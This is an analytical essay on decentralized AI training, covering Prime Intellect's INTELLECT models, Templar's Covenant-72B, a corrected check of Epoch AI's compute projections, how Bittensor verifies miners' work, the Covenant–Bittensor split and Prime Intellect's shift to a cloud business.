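A decentralized network could probably have done part of INTELLECT-3's training. During RL, 44 of the 60 machines in use were generating answers, which is the job that INTELLECT-2's contributors did. Epoch AI thinks that INTELLECT-3 paves the way for larger decentralized RL runs. The practical difficulty is the model's size. At 16 bits per parameter it takes up 212 gigabytes, and the cluster updated it about every 25 minutes. At 500 Mbps, a contributor would need nearly an hour to download each version, so the answers would be two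 or three updates behind, within the limit of eight set by Senghaas and colleagues. At 60 Mbps, the download would take almost eight hours, and the contributor would start about 19 updates behind.

Contributors would also need much better hardware than INTELLECT-2 required. According to Prime Intellect's instructions, *INTELLECT-3.1* (2025), a later model of the same size, runs on two H200s, which rules out an ordinary gaming PC.

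INTELLECT-3.1 is INTELLECT-3 with more RL, mainly on math, programming and tool use. Prime Intellect published no scores with it. The company announced no newer INTELLECT model on its blog through early June 2026, when most of its posts were about training tools and partnerships. It has continued to rely on Z.ai's work. *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026) describes how the company rewrote its own coding software that autumn with more than 2,000 AI agents running on Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

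### How far behind?

Release dates give a rough measure of the gap. Meta released LLaMA-2-70B in July 2023, and decentralized pre-training produced a comparable model 32 months later. LLaMA-2 was already behind the frontier when it came out, because OpenAI had released the stronger GPT-4 that March. As of December 2026, the best model from decentralized pre-training is therefore more than three and a half years behind the leading closed models.

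MMLU-Pro allows a more direct comparison, at least with open models. The chat version of Covenant-72B scored 40.9, while DeepSeek v3.2, which was already available in 2025, scored 84.6. The two teams tested their models differently, and some of the gap comes from post-training. Lidin and colleagues left out examples of extended reasoning when they fine-tuned Covenant-72B, whereas DeepSeek v3.2 is a reasoning model. RL like that used for INTELLECT-2 might therefore close part of the gap without another pre-training run. Applying it to Covenant-72B is the obvious next experiment, and would show how well a model can perform when a decentralized network does both the pre-training and the RL.

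Decentralized projects could also catch up by training more efficiently. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes how Magic, a company without a frontier lab's chips, matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model of 2026, at predicting text the models hadn't seen. Magic used about a fiftieth of DeepSeek's compute, or roughly half of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. That is about a third of the compute used for Covenant-72B, so a network of Covenant's size could already do such a run if it had the method and could make it work over slow connections.

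This is the most hopeful comparison for decentralized training, because Covenant-72B's scores are far below the best that its compute could achieve. It offers less hope of catching the frontier, because better training recipes help companies with more chips at least as much. Magic, for example, went on to use ten times as much compute, at a cost of about $4 million, and got a better model than any open base model available.

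## Can a decentralized network gather enough computing power?

A decentralized network probably won't gather enough computing power this decade, according to Epoch AI. Its analyst expects engineers to work around slow connections but doubts that independent contributors will ever supply enough chips. The estimate behind that view contains some arithmetic errors, but correcting them makes the outlook for decentralized training worse.

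### Epoch's estimate

When Epoch AI published its estimate in December 2025, the largest decentralized runs had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1,000 times less than Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10^26. Templar, the largest active network, was then training Covenant-72B. Epoch estimated Templar's speed at 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about 300 times slower than a frontier data center such as Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta.

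But the compute used in decentralized runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier training compute was growing 5-fold a year. Epoch calculated that if both trends held, decentralized runs would catch up in five and a half years, around the middle of 2031.

Epoch looked at two older networks to judge how long such growth could last. Folding@home, whose volunteers lend their computers to simulate proteins, peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s. A hundred days at that speed comes to about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, similar in scale to the training of GPT-4. Bitcoin's participants run machines to compete for new coins. Epoch valued this equipment at about $30 billion by multiplying the network's total speed by a mining company's cost per unit of speed. The same money spent on AI hardware would buy roughly a one-gigawatt site, enough for a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

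Epoch concluded that decentralized networks could become 30 to 3,000 times larger and, with longer runs, train models on 50 to 5,000 times more compute. It thought the current growth rate could therefore last another three to six years.

### Checking the arithmetic

A 1,000-fold gap that shrinks 4-fold a year closes in about five years, since 4^5 is 1,024. Epoch's figure of five and a half years implies a gap of about 2,000-fold, a minor discrepancy that may come from rounding. Measured against Consilience, at 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP, the gap is about 1,700-fold and would take 5.4 years to close at the same rate.

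A bigger problem is that Epoch's range of three to six years doesn't match growth of 20-fold a year. At that rate, a 50-fold increase takes only 1.3 years (log 50 ÷ log 20), and a 5,000-fold increase takes 2.8. The range fits growth of 4-fold a year, which is the rate at which the gap closes, so the analyst may have used the wrong rate.

The error matters because six years of rapid growth would be just enough to catch the frontier. With the correct figures, decentralized training reaches both ceilings while it is still well behind:

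| Ceiling | Largest run (FLOP) | Years to reach it at 20-fold growth | Frontier's remaining lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding@home's peak speed | 2 × 10^25 | 1.3 | About 160-fold |
| Bitcoin's $30 billion, spent on AI hardware | 3 × 10^27 | 2.8 | About 20-fold |

After that, the gap with the frontier would widen again. So Epoch's conclusion that networks won't catch up this decade still holds, and under Epoch's assumptions they wouldn't catch up later either.

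Those assumptions could be too pessimistic. Thirty billion dollars will buy faster chips in 2028 than it did in 2025, so the Bitcoin ceiling should rise. Growth in the computing power used for frontier training could also slow. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If growth in frontier training slowed to that rate, a network at the Bitcoin ceiling would be within a factor of three of the frontier.

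### How fast was Templar?

Templar can't have been training Covenant-72B at 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The run took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, so at that speed it would have lasted six days. But Templar Research's *Checkpoint One* gives the launch date as 12 September, and the run was still going when Epoch published on 29 December.

The settings that Lidin and colleagues reported allow a better estimate. In each round, an average of 16.9 participants each took 30 steps, with 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step. A round took 1,270 seconds, including communication:

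- tokens per round = 16.9 × 30 × 192 × 2,048 ≈ 200 million
- FLOP per round = 6 × 72.7 billion × 200 million ≈ 8.7 × 10^19
- speed = 8.7 × 10^19 ÷ 1,270 seconds ≈ 7 × 10^16 FLOP/s

That is about 13 times slower than the quoted figure and more than 4,000 times slower than Fairwater. Epoch may have quoted the chips' theoretical maximum. About 24 participants were active at a time, each with at least eight B200s. Nvidia rates a B200 at roughly 4.5 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second, which gives a total of about 9 × 10^17.

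Epoch's ceilings don't seem to depend on the mistake. Folding@home's peak is only 2.7 times the quoted speed, but it is 30 times Templar's speed with a full round of 20 participants, which matches the multiple Epoch gives. The article had no correction as of June 2026.

### Growth since the estimate

Decentralized training has fallen well behind the trend of 20-fold growth a year. Covenant-72B, apparently still the largest run, finished pre-training by early February 2026 and used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 had in late 2024. That is about 6-fold growth a year, barely faster than the frontier. At 20-fold a year, the largest run would have reached about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP by late 2026, 50 times as much as Covenant-72B used.

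There have been only a few of these runs, so one big project could change the trend. Growth was also easier at the start, when going from a handful of hobbyists' chips to a hundred data-center chips was a huge percentage increase.

The frontier is harder to measure because leading labs rarely publish their compute. In mid-2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run and estimated that frontier training compute was growing about 5-fold a year. If that trend has continued since Grok 4's release in July 2025, the largest run now uses around ten times as much compute as Grok 4 and about 10,000 times as much as Covenant-72B.

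Bitcoin's $30 billion also looks less impressive next to recent AI spending. Epoch AI's *Publications* reports that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The Bitcoin figure is the value of existing equipment, while Anthropic's is quarterly spending, but at that pace Anthropic would spend the value of the whole Bitcoin network in about nine months.

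### The chips outside the biggest data center

Weisser's side can reasonably reply that most of the world's AI chips are outside any single site. Epoch counted computing power equal to 15.7 million H100s worldwide, and the largest sites had about 300,000 each, or less than 2% of the total. Some of the rest sits idle. A network wouldn't have to build anything if the owners agreed to lend or rent out their chips.

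Prime Intellect designed its marketplace to gather computing power. Weisser told The Cognitive Revolution that the company doesn't buy hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of compute and is "more like Airbnb" than a hotel. At the time, customers could rent an H200 through the marketplace for $1.49 an hour.

Matching a 300,000-chip site would take about 2% of the world's stock, or more than 10% if Epoch's rough sixfold penalty for using 10,000 nodes is right. But chips outside the largest site aren't necessarily available. That stock includes Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, most of which sit in those companies' own data centers, and many of the rest belong to other large companies that need them.

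This much compute would also be expensive, even at low hourly prices. If H200s cost $1.49 an hour each and ran at 40% of their rated speed, Grok 4's compute would cost about $500 million before any penalty for decentralization. That is more than three times what Prime Intellect has raised in total.

Neither of Epoch's older networks offers much hardware for training. Bitcoin machines can't train models, because their chips perform only one kind of calculation. Bitcoin does show how much people will invest when a network pays them, but training is at a disadvantage because Bitcoin miners hardly need to communicate and anyone can check their work almost instantly. Folding@home's volunteers mostly had ordinary computers, whereas each Covenant-72B participant needed at least eight B200s. A B200 is a little more than twice as fast as an H100, so matching the largest sites would take around 16,000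 such participants, compared with Covenant-72B's average of 17.

Reinforcement learning (RL) could widen the pool because its contributors only generate answers. Covenant AI said this work accounts for more than 80% of RL's cost, according to *Covenant AI's TGIF Recap* in TAO Daily, a trade site that covers Bittensor, the blockchain network that hosted Templar. The company also found that each training step changes only about 1% of a model's stored weights, so its RL network sent contributors those changes, about 108 megabytes at a time, instead of the full 14-gigabyte model. This makes it much easier for people with slow connections to help.

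### Paying contributors with a share

A startup can't afford to rent as many chips as a frontier lab uses, but it could offer chip owners a share of whatever the network builds. Prime Intellect planned to do this from the start. In their 2024 announcement, quoted by NFTgators, Weisser and Hagemann wrote that anyone could "contribute compute, capital and code" and share in the ownership of the resulting models. A press release carried by TMCnet (2024) also mentioned collective governance.

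By early 2025 the company had a four-part plan: create a marketplace for compute, write software for distributed training, train scientific models, and launch a protocol through which people would collectively own AI models. Weisser's broader reason for the protocol was that people will want to "own a piece of a superintelligent system" when AI does most of the valuable work.

Crypto investors backed decentralized training early. CoinFund invested in the company's seed round, which Rowe put at $5.5 million. CoinFund's founder, who argues the optimistic case for decentralized training, may well be right but has a financial interest in its success.

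Prime Intellect had yet to launch its ownership protocol in 2025. Its July 2026 funding announcement, *$130M Series A to Build the Open Superintelligence Stack*, mentions neither a token nor ownership shares for people who contribute compute. Bittensor is therefore the better test of whether tokens can attract computing power.

### How networks check the work

Paying strangers gives them a reason to cheat. A participant could submit random numbers, copy someone else's update or generate answers with a smaller, cheaper model.

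Bittensor consists of many subnets, each with its own task and its own token, and pays contributors, whom it calls miners, in newly issued tokens. Templar was Subnet 3. It used a system called Gauntlet to decide whose updates to accept. In each round, Gauntlet does the following:

1. It runs quick checks on every submission, for example that the participant's copy of the model is up to date.
2. It applies some of the updates to the model one at a time and measures how much each improves predictions on a small batch of text.
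3. It compares the improvement on text assigned to that participant with the improvement on other text. If the second is larger, the participant gets a negative score, because it probably copied an update or didn't train on its own data.
4. It combines these results with the participant's record and selects the best updates for averaging.

The system also scales the updates to a typical size so that a single huge one can't dominate the model. Gauntlet estimates whether an update was useful, but doesn't prove that the participant did the work honestly. It also uses extra compute. Nearly a third of the work participants submitted to Covenant-72B never went into the model, partly because the run kept spare participants on hand.

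Prime Intellect had an easier problem with INTELLECT-2 because its contributors sent back answers. In Prime Intellect's method, TOPLOC, each contributor attaches a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations. A trusted machine then runs the finished answer through the correct model and compares fingerprints. This is much faster than generating the answer one token at a time because the machine can process the whole text at once. A different model, or one compressed too far to save money, produces a different fingerprint.

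Even a working check can reward the wrong thing. TAO Daily reports that miners "broke" the first version of Crusades, another Covenant AI competition, within a day. Covenant AI found that token prices and the cost of B200s left miners little room to improve their methods in its last big run.

### Covenant AI leaves Bittensor

Covenant AI quit Bittensor on 9 April 2026, a month after it published Covenant-72B. In a statement reported in The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), Covenant founder Sam Dare wrote that Bittensor's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, still controlled the supposedly decentralized network. Three people formally manage its upgrades, but Dare said that Steeves dominated the group and made changes whenever he liked. According to Dare, Steeves had also stopped token payments to Covenant's subnets, removed the team's ability to moderate its own channels, and sold tokens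 during disputes to pressure the company.

Steeves disputed all of this. According to The Defiant's *TAO Tanks 20% as Major Subnet Developer Accuses Bittensor Founder*, he replied that he couldn't suspend payments alone and that Dare had shut down his own channels. He acknowledged selling some of Covenant's subnet tokens, but said it was less than 1% of his investment and that the subnets weren't running at the time. Another member of the community accused Dare of selling subnet tokens worth 37,000 TAO, Bittensor's main token, as he left. Nobody had verified this, and Dare hadn't responded.

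TAO fell about 25%, from $338 to a low near $253, erasing close to $900 million in market value. Templar's own token lost almost 63% in a day, though it had risen about 400% in the previous month and was still worth more than before that rise. These swings are a serious problem for anyone who rents B200s in dollars and is paid in tokens. A rising price can attract a lot of hardware, but miners may leave when it falls, and this fall was unrelated to how well the model was training.

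The network survived. *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), by BlockEden.xyz, a company that sells blockchain infrastructure, reports that community members restarted Covenant's three subnets from their public code. Bittensor then introduced a rule that subnet owners must lock up tokens for long periods to keep control, and Victor reported in *Bittensor This Week* in May that the rule was in effect. This makes it more expensive for a developer to leave, but doesn't resolve Dare's complaint about who controls upgrades.

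### The trillion-parameter run

Steeves relaunched Subnet 3 as Teutonic within days and promised to train a much larger model than Covenant-72B. "We are going to train 1 Trillion," he wrote, according to TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking*. BlockEden.xyz expected the run in the second half of May 2026.

It doesn't appear to have happened. Teutonic started with a model of 0.9 billion parameters, and TAO Daily's *Everything Bittensor Shipped in 7 Days* then reported the launch of one with 3.3 billion. By August it had produced an 8.6-billion-parameter model, described in dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*. The next model, with 110 billion parameters, still had random weights that month, according to greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*.

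Teutonic also dropped compute pooling. Steeves, who said he originally wrote Templar's method, considered it too limited because it required everyone to use the same hardware. In the new contest, each miner trains a separate challenger starting from the current best model, and the challenger replaces that model only if it predicts text measurably better. Miners can use any hardware and training method.

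The resulting model is good for its size. It scored 75.3 on MMLU against Covenant-72B's 67.1, although dendriteholdings doesn't identify the training data or say whether anyone checked it for test questions. But the contest is a poor way to gather computing power. Only 203 of 2,163 challenges over 70 days succeeded, and the work behind the rest never entered the final model. Each winning step also came from one miner's machines, so miners can't combine their chips to take a step too large for any of them alone.

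Victor reports that another Bittensor subnet, Chutes, demonstrated training a much larger model over the internet in May, with 176 billion parameters but only four nodes. This is evidence about the engineering, but it gives little indication of how many contributors would join a full run.

### Prime Intellect's change of business

Prime Intellect now makes its money from conventional AI infrastructure. It rents out chips, runs models and helps companies post-train their own. In July 2026, it reported more than 6,000 customers and over $100 million in annualized revenue. It raised $130 million that month at a $1 billion valuation, according to Axios' *Pro Rata Premium First Look* (2026). By October, *Neocloud Prime Intellect Acquires Startup To Speed Up Inference* (Palazzolo) was calling the company a "neocloud", the industry's term for newer businesses that rent out AI computing.

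This is at most a partial reversal, since a compute marketplace was the first part of the original plan. It also doesn't show that decentralized training can't work, because customers who want a model for their own product will pay for a reliable cluster whatever volunteers might achieve elsewhere. The revenue could fund another decentralized run later.

The investment shows that people will pay for Weisser's idea of letting companies own and improve their models. It doesn't support his original projection about pooling the world's spare chips, because the business doesn't depend on that pooling. To catch the frontier, someone would have to assemble networks thousands of times larger than Covenant's, but Prime Intellect says it plans "ever-larger compute clusters" and larger RL runs.
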